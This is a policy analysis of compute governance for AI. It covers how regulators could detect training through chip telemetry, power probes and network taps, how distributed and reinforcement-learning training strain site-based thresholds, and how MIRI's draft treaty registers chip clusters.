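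The owner may not have designed the pods when it signs the power contract, so a cautious rule would treat the site as capable of training until an inspector had approved the network. The owner would give an ordinary notice at the start, with the location and planned capacity, and apply for lighter treatment later. The restricted network could then justify fewer reports or inspections once the site was running, which might be worth more to a company than avoiding the first notice.

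### Confirming the use after opening

An inspector can check the cables, limiters and routers during a visit. Between visits, the authority would need another way to learn what the chips are doing. One option is workload classification, which infers the type of work from measurements such as power use.

*Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) describes a classifier that detects training from telemetry, the readings that Nvidia chips already provide about their own operation. Rahman and Tajdari recorded power, temperature, memory use, data transfers and several other measurements once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The classifier distinguished training from other work with 98.2 percent accuracy, though some forms of disguised training were harder to detect. It needed no access to the model or the training data, so companies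 could keep much of their confidential information private. An operator who controls the software could supply false readings, so Rahman and Tajdari would combine the classifier with hardware that protects the readings from tampering.

An external sensor avoids that problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) describes a test with a probe clamped around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200. From five-second recordings, a classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, even for models it had not seen. Training was easier to recognize partly because the chip's power use changes when it updates the model's parameters. The auditor would own the probe and need access to the building to install and protect it.

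In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of probe to test an operator's declaration. Kimpson recorded one chip while it was idle or serving a model, then had a program flag any later activity that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9 percent of the five-second periods that contained training and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One alarm is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate, a site with 50,000 chips would produce about 5,700 false alarms an hour. Inspectors would probably have to monitor a sample of chips or require stronger evidence before investigating.

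The test also used a model with only 168 million parameters, and the results depended on the reference recording. If the recording included some training, the program could later miss training without any sign of a fault. The authority would therefore have to supervise the recording and occasionally run a known training job to check that the program still detected it.

Measuring the whole building's electricity use would be simpler, since one meter could replace thousands of probes. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) models a site where training produces a regular rhythm in the power signal and inference does not. But the equipment between the chips and the meter can remove that rhythm if it suppresses the same frequencies. A meter might still provide supporting evidence, but the absence of a rhythm does not prove that no training is taking place.

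Network taps could preserve evidence of what data entered or left a site, while a bandwidth cap only limits the amount. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes taps on every data connection between a site and the outside world. A device would compute a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes, and send only the hash to the auditor, while the operator kept the data. The auditor could later select a record and ask the operator to submit the original data to a secure facility, which would check that it matched the hash and repeat the declared computation.

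The auditor could check a random sample instead of every record. If the operator had misreported one record in a thousand, a sample of 3,200 would reveal at least one false record with 96 percent probability. Repeating the computation used to be an unreliable check, because AI chips do not always produce exactly the same output from the same input. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) describes new work by Cankaya showing that an auditor can reproduce the output exactly with enough information about the operator's hardware and software.

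The device exists only as a specification. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a small team could build a demonstration version in a few months. Taps at the edge of a site would make it hard to secretly send out a newly trained model, but they would not directly reveal training inside the site. The site would also need physical monitoring to rule out hidden connections.

Taps on the internal network could capture the gradient exchange itself, but they are harder to build. They would probably use optical splitters, which divert some of the light from a fiber-optic cable. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* notes that engineers still have to determine whether the remaining signal would need amplification and whether manufacturers could make enough equipment for such fast networks. It recommends starting with a demonstration at an existing inference-only installation.

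## Training spread over several sites

Size is the easiest of the three markers to check, but it works only if developers train their largest models in one place. Until recently most of them did, for technical and practical reasons, some of which have weakened.

### Why developers concentrated pre-training

Ordinary data-parallel training exchanges gradients at every step, so one slow link leaves all the other chips idle, as Microsoft's cloud chief technology officer, Mark Russinovich, explains in the company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*. Links between distant sites are more likely to be slow, because signals take longer to arrive and long connections usually carry less data.

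The delay itself is a small obstacle to training across distant sites if they use data parallelism. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* puts the delay at five microseconds per kilometer of fiber, or 10 milliseconds for a round trip between sites 1,000 km apart. Data parallelism needs only one exchange per batch, and a batch took 6.2 seconds in the Llama 3.1 example. Tensor parallelism would be far too slow at that distance because it needs an exchange at every layer. With 100 layers, the chips would wait at least a second on each pass through the model.

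Bandwidth is a bigger obstacle, but a company can overcome it by paying to lay its own cable. Llama's 810 GB gradient would take almost 11 minutes to send over a business internet connection of 10 Gbit/s. Epoch AI assumes that one pair of fibers carries 64 channels of 800 Gbit/s each, which would move the same gradient in about an eighth of a second. Adding chips at either end would not increase this traffic, since each site averages its own gradients first and sends only the result.

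Epoch AI planned a hypothetical training run on 10 GW of power, spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States and connected by 4,800 km of fiber. The run would take about 100 days and use 5 × 10^28 operations, 100 times what Epoch estimates for xAI's Grok 4. Exchanging gradients would add at most five days. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of the buildings.

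Developers have mostly kept each training run on one site because long links between sites create more points of failure, the software is more complicated, and the company needs permits in several states. Epoch AI expects companies to keep preferring large campuses and to spread a run only when they can't get enough power in one place. Getting enough power in one place is increasingly difficult. Grid operators take more than 55 months to process connection requests of 200 MW or more, according to Epoch AI, and utilities are wary of building lines for a customer that might go bankrupt.

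### Microsoft's Fairwater sites

Microsoft has gone furthest in building for this kind of training. Its Fairwater site near Atlanta began operating in October 2025 and shares a design with an earlier project in Mount Pleasant, Wisconsin. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* puts the two roughly 700 miles apart. Microsoft says that spreading the work had become necessary and that it chose a distant second location for its available land and power.

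A dedicated fiber network, the AI WAN, connects the two sites to each other and to Microsoft's older AI supercomputers. Microsoft added 120,000 miles of new and repurposed fiber nationwide in a year, but neither of its descriptions gives the capacity of the link between Wisconsin and Atlanta. At Epoch AI's prices, a new line as long as that link, with 120 fiber pairs, would cost about $67 million. Microsoft planned to invest $7.3 billion in the Wisconsin site alone, according to *Глава Microsoft пообещал досрочно ввести в эксплуатацию*, an article on the Russian trade site ServerNews.

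Microsoft says the network will let sites in different states train a model together, in weeks instead of months. It has not named a model trained this way. Russinovich said of training across regions that "nobody's really run into that problem yet", because nobody had reached the necessary scale. One of the two sites, in Wisconsin, was unfinished when Microsoft announced its "superfactory" in November 2025. It officially opened in June 2026, according to ServerNews' *Microsoft запустила свой самый мощный ИИ ЦОД Fairwater в Висконсине* (2026), so the two sites could hardly have completed a large joint training run before then.

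Microsoft's best-documented recent training run took place at one site, where the company pre-trained the base model for its reasoning model MAI-Thinking-1 on 8,192 Blackwell chips (Microsoft AI, June 2026). That is equivalent to about 20,000 H100s, or a fifth of the cluster threshold in the proposed US rule. OpenAI also uses the Fairwater network and may have trained across it without saying so.

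The Atlanta site would be a very large training cluster even without the link. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the site could sustain about 3 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit training. At that speed, it would finish a run of 10^26 operations, the level reportable under the proposed US rule, in less than four days. Microsoft needs several sites only for much larger runs, and an authority that asked for notice of each big site would already know about both of the linked sites.

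### Gemini and other training across buildings

Google reported in 2023 that it had trained Gemini Ultra, the largest of its first Gemini models, across several data centers, and it later said the same of Gemini 2.5. In both cases it divided the data among groups of chips and kept the groups synchronized. Epoch AI describes the buildings used for Gemini 2.5 as near one another, so that run does not show that the method works across a continent. In May 2025, Nvidia tested it over a longer distance by training a model with 340 billion parameters between two data centers 1,000 km apart.

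Google trained Gemini 2.5 on pods of 8,960 chips. Each pod has a peak of about 4 × 10^18 operations per second at 16-bit precision, so a company would need 25 of them to reach the US threshold of 10^20. The 2023 executive order counted only machines in a single data center. Under that order, 30 pods in three buildings on one campus might have been one reportable cluster or three smaller ones below the threshold, depending on whether "a single datacenter" meant a building or a campus. Google has not published how many pods it used, so it is unclear whether its training run came near the threshold.

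### Low-communication training

The methods used for Gemini and planned for Fairwater still exchange gradients at every step. Low-communication training reduces the number of exchanges. Each group of chips starts with the same copy of the model and trains it separately, on different data, for many steps. The groups then average the changes to their parameters, apply the average to the shared model, and begin again. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a version called DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", in which groups could train for up to 500 steps between exchanges with only a small loss in performance.

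The separate copies drift apart between exchanges, so their averaged changes are less useful than changes computed together. Epoch AI calculates from published experiments that going from one group to eight has the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a study of what these methods mean for regulation, gives a more favorable account of the same research, noting that DiLoCo can outperform ordinary training in some settings and that results improve as models get larger. The two accounts are compatible if the gains appear with few groups and the losses with many.

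The strongest recent result comes from the same team at Google. *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard 2026) describes training a model with 12 billion parameters across four regions of the United States, over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which data centers can often get from existing lines. The run was more than 20 times faster than conventional synchronized training would have been on those connections. In separate tests on Google's Gemma 4 models, those trained with this method averaged 64.1 percent on benchmarks, compared with 64.4 percent for those trained the ordinary way.

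The groups in this version do not have to wait for each other. The team deliberately disabled hardware during training, and the remaining groups kept training until the missing ones returned. Chips of different generations could also share a run, which would ease the mixed-hardware problem xAI reportedly had. But a 12-billion-parameter model is small, and the method is not yet reliable under all conditions. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* (2026), which tests another variant on slow connections, still calls fully fault-tolerant training a challenge, especially when several delays happen at once.

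Volunteers and start-ups have also used related methods to train models over the public internet. As of May 2026, the largest published run based on DiLoCo was Covenant-72B, which has 72.7 billion parameters. Epoch AI had estimated that earlier internet runs, which used various methods, took up to 6 × 10^23 operations, about the same scale as Covenant-72B.

| Training run or threshold | Operations | Multiple of Covenant-72B |
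|---|---|---|
| Covenant-72B | 4.8 × 10^23 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V3, at six operations per active parameter per token | 3.3 × 10^24 | 7 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 79 |
| Reportable run under the proposed US rule | 10^26 | 208 |
| Grok 4, as estimated by Epoch AI | 5 × 10^26 | About 1,000 |

Grok 4 came out in July 2025, so the gap to the newest models is probably larger. In late 2025, Epoch AI found that internet training runs had been growing 20-fold a year, compared with fivefold for the largest conventional runs. At those rates, the internet runs would catch up in five or six years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen this decade, mainly because the organizers would struggle to assemble enough chips. It considers bandwidth a smaller problem.

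### Whether dispersed training defeats a cluster threshold

Robi Rahman of MIRI asks in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) what would happen if a well-funded developer used these methods to avoid regulation. He tested the idea against MIRI's own draft treaty, which has the lowest cluster threshold of any proposal he considers. His simulator, based on published experiments, estimates how much useful training a dispersed set of chips could do.

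He concludes that such training could exceed every compute limit now in law or under discussion, even if each cluster were too small to require registration. This is a projection, and nobody has trained a model this way at that scale. The experiments behind the main efficiency estimates used models of at most 16 billion parameters and at most 16 groups of chips, far fewer than his largest scenarios require. The hardware for a run of 10^26 operations would cost billions of dollars, and the model would be worse than one trained with the same number of operations at one site. Rahman calls the added cost "economically unpalatable" at present, but thinks stricter rules could make developers willing to pay it.

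Rahman mainly recommends a registry that tracks who owns AI chips, ideally combined with chips that can prove where they are. Current chips cannot do this in the way he proposes. Dispersed training needs more chips than ordinary training, so a good registry makes it harder to hide. Dispersed training also needs more staff, and Rahman would offer rewards and legal protection to staff who report it. He rates both measures as highly effective against private groups but less so against governments. He would also add short-notice inspections, investigations of finances and purchases, and a limit on memory alongside the treaty's limit on computing speed.

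Rahman does not recommend limiting or monitoring ordinary internet connections because he considers this too burdensome or too easy to defeat. The bandwidth caps described earlier could still be used, since they apply inside a site that inspectors already know about, but they cannot help an authority find an unreported site.

His findings are most damaging to a treaty that bans large training runs, since a ban gives developers a strong reason to hide them. A national notification rule only requires companies to provide information, and a company would be foolish to accept the extra hardware, the weaker model and the risk of an informant just to avoid filing a notice. The more likely problem is a company that spreads its chips across sites for ordinary reasons, such as a power shortage, and never crosses the threshold at any one of them.

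### Size as a marker

Under the hypothetical 50 MW threshold used earlier, a company that could get only 40 MW in each of three towns would not have to give notice, while a rival with 120 MW on one campus would, even though the two might train equally large models. This gap matters much less at the largest scale. Even the smallest of the 23 sites in Epoch AI's 10 GW plan would use 300 MW and hold about 110,000 Blackwell chips, whose combined capacity at 16-bit precision is nearly three times the US threshold. A rule based on single sites would cover every site in that plan but miss combinations of medium-sized sites.

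The Bureau of Industry and Security tried to cover such combinations in 2024 by counting sites as one cluster if links of more than 300 Gbit/s joined them. Google's experiment trained one model across the four regions over links of 2 to 5 Gbit/s, which suggests that this test is already out of date. Adding up all the AI capacity that one company owns or rents would be safer. Once the total passed the threshold, the company would list every site above some lower minimum, so officials could still see which building was new. Rented capacity would need care, because the owner and the tenant might both report it or each leave it to the other.

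Judging sites by size also produces false positives, because some very large sites only serve users. Colossus 1 may have been such a site since it was leased to Anthropic. *Maia 200* (2026) describes Microsoft's own inference chip, which is in production and can be connected in clusters of thousands. Rahman cites an estimate that running a model over its lifetime generally takes between a tenth and ten times as much computing as training it. A successful developer may therefore need as much capacity to serve its users as to train its next model, and an official who assumed every large site was for training would often be wrong.

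For a notification rule, requiring an unnecessary notice is a less serious error than missing a necessary one. Covering a site unnecessarily would be harder to justify if the rule required a permit or limited what the site could do.

The main advantage of size is that outsiders can see it, often years before a site opens. The Fairwater campus in Wisconsin has three buildings totaling 1.2 million square feet on 315 acres, according to Data Center Frontier's *Inside Microsoft’s Global AI Infrastructure*. Construction began in 2023, about three years before the official opening. ServerNews reports that Microsoft received permission in January 2026 for 15 more data center buildings there. An official could learn of these plans from local permits without asking what Microsoft intended to run in the buildings, and could then track construction with satellite images.

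Applying for grid power also creates a record. If a large grid connection takes more than four years to approve, the utility knows about the project long before the owner has chosen its chips. Owners can shorten the wait by generating their own electricity, as xAI did for the first stages of Colossus, but the turbines need space and fuel and are also visible. Despite his doubts about small clusters, Rahman thinks data centers at the scale of leading developers are impossible to hide because of their power use and physical size.

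However, a site's computing capacity can rise while its building and power supply stay the same. Microsoft has approved Nvidia's new Vera Rubin systems for its data centers. ServerNews' *ЦОД проекта Fairwater заработал в Висконсине* reports that these systems can run beside Blackwell chips without changes to the infrastructure and deliver up to ten times as much inference per megawatt. That is the best case for a new product, but even with a much smaller gain, a threshold in megawatts would have to fall over time to keep covering the same computing capacity. A threshold in operations per second would require the owner to report again when it replaced its chips.

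## Reinforcement learning and automated research on inference hardware

When developers spread pre-training over several sites, every site still computes gradients, but in reinforcement learning (RL) most of the chips may never do so. Those chips run the model much as they would for a customer and send the resulting text to a smaller group of chips that updates the parameters.

### One step of reinforcement learning

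*TensorHub* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes the software that ByteDance, TikTok's parent company, uses to move parameters during RL. The paper divides the work into generating, scoring and training, after which the new parameters go back to the generating machines.

Suppose the task is a math problem. The model writes 16 separate attempts, and a program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a score of 1 or 0. If the task has no answer that a program can check, another model may score the attempts. The training cluster then compares each attempt's score with those of the other attempts on the same problem. If 4 of the 16 are right, the average score is 0.25, so in the simplest version each right attempt counts as +0.75 and each wrong one as −0.25. The cluster computes a gradient and uses it to update the model's parameters, making the tokens in the right attempts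 more likely and those in the wrong attempts less likely. It then sends the new parameters to the generating machines.

| Stage | Type of computation | What crosses the network |
|---|---|---|
| Generate attempts | Inference | Text |
| Score them | An ordinary program, or inference by a judging model | Text and scores |
| Update the parameters | Training | Gradients, within the training cluster |
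| Send out the new parameters | None | The whole model, or the parts that changed |

The machines that generate text work in groups that each hold one copy of the model, and the groups don't need to exchange data with one another while generating. According to Ye and colleagues, the text takes up little data, but the parameters can amount to several terabytes, and the groups need a new set every few minutes to few tens of minutes.

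### INTELLECT-2

In 2025 the company Prime Intellect ran these stages in different places. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) reports two weeks of RL experiments on QwQ-32B, an existing reasoning model with 32 billion parameters. Prime Intellect did all the updating on its own cluster, while outside contributors connected over the internet and generated the attempts on whatever suitable chips they had.

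In each step, the contributors' machines generated 16 attempts at each of 256 problems, or 4,096 in total, drawn from a collection of 285,000 math and coding tasks. If every attempt had run to 10,000 tokens, the longest length the team asked for, the text would have totaled about 160 MB at four bytes per token. The parameters sent to the contributors' machines took up 62 GB.

Sending the updated parameters to all the machines took 14 minutes on average, a rate of about 590 Mbit/s. The team kept its chips busy by letting contributors generate attempts with parameters that were two or more steps old. It had first tried this on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, where delays of up to four steps did no visible harm. In the main run, the training cluster needed about 21 minutes per step, and enough checked attempts for the next batch were ready about 29 minutes after each transfer.

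Jaghouar and colleagues write in one passage that generation used 4.5 times as much computation as training, and in another that it used roughly four times as much, so about four fifths of all operations were inference.

The finished model was only slightly better than the starting model. Its score rose from 76.6 to 78.8 on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, and from 66.1 to 67.8 on a coding benchmark. It gained a tenth of a point on the 2025 AIME and fell from 83.4 to 81.5 on a test of following instructions. It also did not learn to keep to a requested length. Jaghouar and colleagues note that QwQ-32B had already undergone a great deal of RL, which left less room for improvement. The experiment is therefore good evidence that generation can happen almost anywhere, but much weaker evidence about how much a model can improve this way.

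### Larger models and smaller updates

Prime Intellect's next model was larger, with 106 billion parameters, 12 billion of them active for each token. *INTELLECT-3* (2025) describes RL on up to 512 H200s, starting from another developer's base model, GLM-4.5-Air. Those chips have about half a percent of the capacity that would meet the proposed US cluster threshold.

Other developers have since reduced the amount of data that an update requires. *AuroraRL* (Ruan, Luo and colleagues, 2026) found that a single RL step changed only 1 to 3 percent of a model's parameters. The main reason is that RL makes very small corrections. Its learning rate, which sets the size of each correction, is around one millionth, about a hundredth of the usual rate in pre-training.

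Most of the corrections are then too small to change the rounded values that the generating machines use. These machines store parameters in a 16-bit format whose values near 0.01 are about 0.00006 apart. If each step moves a parameter of that size by 0.000001, its rounded value changes about once in 60 steps. The training cluster keeps a more precise copy, so the small corrections still add up. *AReaL-DTE* (2026), which describes another system for moving parameters, confirms that consecutive steps change only a small fraction of the rounded values.

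Ruan and colleagues sent only the changes to the model, which cut each transfer for a model with 8 billion parameters by a factor of 79, from 16 GB to about 0.2 GB. A 1 Gbit/s link can carry that in under two seconds, compared with more than two minutes for the full model. They trained models of 4 to 14 billion parameters across up to four regions, at speeds within 9 percent of an ideal single data center.

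The same saving would have shrunk INTELLECT-2's updates to about 0.8 GB. Each update would then take under two hours to send, even under the 1 Mbit/s cap that Scher and Thiergart suggested. The cap would slow the run several-fold, far less than the hundredfold slowdown it is supposed to impose. Sarbakysh and Moskvin, who did not test RL, acknowledge that the traffic gap holds mainly for pre-training that updates all of a model's weights.

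The largest documented case is Composer 2, a coding model from the software company Cursor. Ruan and colleagues report that it has 1.04 trillion parameters and that its RL run used AI chips in three regions because no single region could hold the whole system. Four more regions supplied ordinary processors for the simulated workspaces where the model practiced. *Kimi K3 on Fireworks*, by Fireworks AI, which supplied the infrastructure, reports three or four clusters worldwide and claims that each update transferred over 98 percent less data. At two bytes per parameter, that would reduce a 2.1 TB transfer to about 42 GB or less. Fireworks sells this service, but its figure is close to the saving Ruan and colleagues measured.

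ByteDance uses its system in production. In one test, Ye and colleagues trained a small model on 16 chips while 8 chips in a second data center generated attempts. The chips at the second site were optimized for inference, and a developer may not have such chips at its training site. An inspector who classified the second site by its hardware would have called it an inference site, although everything it produced in the test went into training.

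### How much of training is generation

DeepSeek spent only about 0.2 percent of V3's chip-hours on post-training. Reinforcement learning has grown since then, as xAI's use of Colossus for Grok 4 suggests, but developers seldom reveal how they divide their computing. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, that DeepSeek was the only developer of reasoning models that had given detailed information about its methods or the computing they used.

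Generation usually takes most of the time in RL, and Ye and colleagues cite work in which it took more than 90 percent. Jaghouar and colleagues expect its share to rise as developers move to harder tasks, because a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand tries, only about 1.6 percent of groups of 16 will contain a success, so the developer would have to generate about 1,000 attempts for every 16 it could use.

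Synthetic data, meaning training examples that a model has written, also comes from inference. Before INTELLECT-2, Prime Intellect had collected two million worked solutions that contributors generated with DeepSeek-R1. Generating synthetic data is even harder to recognize than RL because the machines can run the same model throughout, without updates. The text might also sit in storage for months before anyone trains on it.

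Erben and colleagues conclude that these methods have weakened the link between pre-training compute and what a model can do. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model may pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Erben and colleagues would count all computation that contributes directly to parameter updates, unless a specific exclusion applies. On a natural reading, this includes the computation used to generate attempts during RL, wherever the chips are.

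One proposal would have developers notify the Commission when they commit resources to pre-training. This would give early warning of a new base model, but it is a poor fit for INTELLECT-2, whose developer did no pre-training of its own.

### What a site that only generates attempts should declare

A site that only generates attempts for reinforcement learning doesn't change the model's parameters, so its owner can honestly call the work inference. The proposed US rule defined training broadly enough to cover the whole reinforcement learning loop, but it left unclear whether a site running only part of the loop counted as a training site.

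The choice matters under a split threshold. Suppose a developer updates a model at a 40 MW site and generates the attempts at a 160 MW site in another state. This is the same one-to-four ratio as in INTELLECT-2 if power use is proportional to computing. With the hypothetical thresholds of 50 MW for most sites and 200 MW for inference, neither site has to give notice, because the first is below 50 MW and the second is an inference site below 200 MW. A single threshold of 50 MW would have covered the larger site.

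An exemption based on network design has a similar gap. A site divided into separate pods can still generate attempts for reinforcement learning if each pod can receive updates to the model. Monitors that look for signs of parameter changes, such as a distinctive pattern in a chip's power use, would find none, because generating attempts does not change the parameters.

Calling the larger site a training site would also be misleading, since it may be unable to update a large model. A separate entry for "generating data to train models", listing the developer and the approximate share of the site involved, would be more accurate. The entry should cover synthetic data as well as RL. Otherwise, a developer could avoid it by saving the generated text and training on it later.

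Operators would find it hard to keep this entry current. ByteDance's software starts extra generation when chips are spare and stops immediately when other work needs them. Fireworks says that Composer 2's RL ran on capacity that was also serving customers. Fireworks AI's *frontier rl is cheaper than you think* adds that a generating cluster can fetch its updates from shared storage, without connecting directly to the training cluster. The owner of such a site might not know where the training takes place, or even that it is happening.

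The developer does know, so the developer should be required to report, perhaps once a year and only above a minimum amount of computing. For RL, inspectors could check how often a site receives new parameters. A site that serves customers loads a new model occasionally, whereas a site that generates attempts for RL receives new parameters many times a day. Compressing the updates makes this pattern harder to notice but does not remove it.

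Inspectors could also confirm which model a machine had run. Prime Intellect had to do this because it did not trust its contributors, and its method can check an attempt up to 100 times faster than a machine can generate it. However, confirming which model wrote a text does not show whether the text went to a customer or a training cluster.

### Inference capacity as a reason for notice

Another argument is that an authority should know about large inference sites even if their output is never used to train a model, because the sites' capacity limits how many AI agents can work at the same time. An agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a code editor.

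A rough calculation for the 100 MW site assumes that each agent generates 50 tokens per second. In Scher and Thiergart's Llama example, 128 H100s generate about 8,000 tokens per second, enough for 160 agents, so a site with 100,000 H100s could run about 125,000. Sarbakysh and Moskvin give a figure of up to 10,000 tokens per second per chip for newer hardware and a more efficient model, so a site with 50,000 Blackwell chips could run up to 10 million. Real numbers would differ because agents also read long documents and wait for their tools, but dividing the site into pods would hardly reduce the number of agents it could run.

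The work those agents do matters more than their number. *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes coding agents as moving from short exchanges to tasks that would take a person hours. If agents can do useful AI research, an inference site can speed up the development of new models without training any. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for frontier AI research. Even the lower estimate of the number of agents at the 100 MW site exceeds that, although a running agent is not equivalent to an experienced researcher.

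Faster research would also weaken thresholds based on training. The draft treaty cites a historical trend in which better methods cut the computing needed for a given capability threefold each year. After three years at that pace, a result that once took 10^26 operations would take 3.7 × 10^24, about as many as DeepSeek used to pre-train V3. Agents that found better methods sooner would shorten that period.

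MIRI's treaty focuses on preventing dangerous models from being trained. MIRI writes that once a model exists that could cause a catastrophe merely by running, or that could automate much of AI development, controls would have to cover inference too, and it expects those controls to be more invasive. Requiring notice that a site exists is a milder measure, and it would give an authority a list of places where it could begin applying such controls.

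There are reasonable objections to relying on capacity alone. A large inference site may only serve a popular chatbot, and its size is weak evidence of what its agents are allowed to do. Research also requires experiments, many of which are training runs, so a company with a million agents could still lack the chips to test their ideas. However, some of those experiments would be small enough to run inside a single pod, and a company could use part of an inference site for them.

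If an authority wants to track inference, operations per second is a poor unit. A site full of Nvidia's H20s, which have slow processors and fast memory, could stay well below a threshold set in operations per second and still run a great many agents. Megawatts or total memory bandwidth would be a better measure.

### Which aims a split threshold can still serve

Supporters of a split threshold can reasonably answer much of this by pointing out that every RL run described here began with a pre-trained model, and that pre-training still works best on large clusters of tightly synchronized chips. The small gains in INTELLECT-2 also suggest that more RL may be a poor substitute for a better base model. Jaghouar and colleagues thought that larger improvements would probably need a stronger base model or better training tasks. A government that mainly wants warning of new, larger base models could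 exempt inference sites and accept that it will miss some RL.

The reply is weaker if the concern is what models can do. DeepSeek turned V3's base model into a strong reasoning model, R1, largely through RL. Developers can also download capable base models, as Prime Intellect did, so another company may have done the pre-training years earlier in another country.

| Aim of the rule | How well a higher threshold for inference sites serves it |
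|---|---|
| Early warning of new, larger base models | Fairly well, if a site earns the exemption by its design |
| Finding the sites involved in RL | Partly: it covers large updating clusters and misses generating sites |
| Estimating all the computing behind a model | Poorly, unless developers also report RL and synthetic data |
| Knowing how many agents a company could run | Poorly, because it exempts the most relevant sites |
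| Knowing where a dangerous model could be running | Poorly, for the same reason |

An authority that wanted early warning only of base models would still need to know when that choice had become outdated. The simplest way to find out would be to ask the largest developers each year how they had divided their computing among pre-training, RL and synthetic data. If the share used for generation grew from a fraction of a percent, as in V3, to most of the total, as in INTELLECT-2, most of the computing used to make new models would take place at the exempt sites.

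## The MIRI draft treaty: one threshold for every use

If an authority registers every cluster above one size, it does not have to decide in advance whether generating attempts for reinforcement learning counts as training. The fullest published rule of this kind is MIRI's draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, released in November 2025 and later revised. MIRI's researchers think that superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks, would plausibly lead to human extinction if built with today's methods. Under their draft, the United States and China would lead a coalition of states that stops large training runs but lets people keep using existing models.

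The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also ban post-training above 10^23 operations on models that existed before the treaty. A company could serve those older models from a data center of any size, but the host country would still have to register the data center.

### What counts as a covered chip cluster

The draft requires states to register every "covered chip cluster", which is any group of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than 1,280 GB of memory, the amount 16 H100s hold. Two standard eight-H100 servers are exactly at the limit, and a third exceeds it. The computing limit is about 1.6 × 10^16 operations per second. The proposed US threshold for clusters was 6,300 times higher.

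Chips count together if they meet any one of these conditions:

- They are in the same place. One of MIRI's examples is three H100 servers in the same building, with no mention of a network between them.
- The links between separate machines add up to more than 25 Gbit/s.
- They are networked to work on the same task, at any speed.

Under the first condition, if three tenants in a shared building each installed one H100 server, they would together form a covered cluster, although none of them owned more than eight chips. *Compute at Scale* (Pilz and Heim, 2023), a survey of the industry, estimates that about 40 percent of data centers rent space to other companies for their hardware. The draft places the duty to register on the state, so each government would have to work out who files.

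For the second condition, MIRI wanted a speed that ordinary people would never exceed by accident. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that 25 Gbit/s is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data center. The draft also specifies that the figure is a sum, while the US proposal left this open.

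The third condition is the only one that depends on what the chips are doing. It covers small groups of chips that train a model together over the internet. It is hard to enforce because an inspector who found one group might have no evidence that it was part of a larger training run, and its owner could deny it.

### Why MIRI added the memory limit

The 2025 definition counted only computing capacity. An evader could have collected thousands of chips in groups just below the limit and trained a model across all of them. MIRI added the memory limit in April 2026, after Rahman's simulations of dispersed training suggested that this was a serious gap.

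Lucid Computing used a figure of eight bytes per parameter for its rack design. At that rate, 1,280 GB is enough memory to train a model of 160 billion parameters, not counting intermediate results. An evader training a larger model would have to split it across several groups, which would increase the traffic between them.

The limit matters most for chips with slow processors and a lot of memory. Nvidia's H20 has about 15 percent of the H100's processing speed but 96 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB. A group could contain 106 H20s without being covered under the original definition, but only 13 under the revised one. MIRI estimates that the change nearly doubles the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and requires five times as many groups. The run would then need tens of thousands of sites, with technicians visiting each one. Like Rahman's other results, these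 figures are projections.

MIRI meant the memory limit to cover training, but it also covers more hardware suited to inference. Two servers with eight H20s each have the processing capacity of only 2.4 H100s, yet their 1,536 GB of memory is enough to require registration. The capacity limit also covers fast chips with little memory. Only 85 of Groq's first-generation chips would exceed it, and a 70-billion-parameter model needs about 610, so a Groq site serving such a model would be covered no matter how poorly suited it was to training.

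### Registering first and classifying later

Article V of the draft gives each state 120 days to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register. Each entry lists the location, the type and number of chips, their serial numbers where available, and the network that connects them. States must update the register at least every 90 days. They do not have to record what the chips are used for. MIRI's notes apply the definition of a covered cluster to any chips above the limit that "could be configured for training or running AIs", and include every supercomputer among the examples. A supercomputer that a government uses only to forecast the weather would therefore be covered.

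Use becomes relevant at the next stage, under Article VII. Inspectors would first establish whether a cluster was running existing models or training new ones. They would rely on visits, cameras, measurements and the operator's own declarations, similar to the methods described earlier. If they could not be sure enough, the operator would have to switch the chips off.

Under the draft treaty, when the evidence is unclear, the owner cannot use the chips until inspectors are satisfied. A higher threshold for declared inference sites would instead exempt an owner whose declaration nobody can check.

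Once inspectors know how a data center is used, that use determines what its owner may do. Inference on existing models can continue. Training is unrestricted, subject to approval or banned depending on its size, though the treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars. MIRI also suggests that data centers formerly used to train the most advanced models might need closer monitoring than others. The technical body could also impose a bandwidth cap like the one described earlier. An owner with a restricted network might therefore face less scrutiny from inspectors, but would still have to register.

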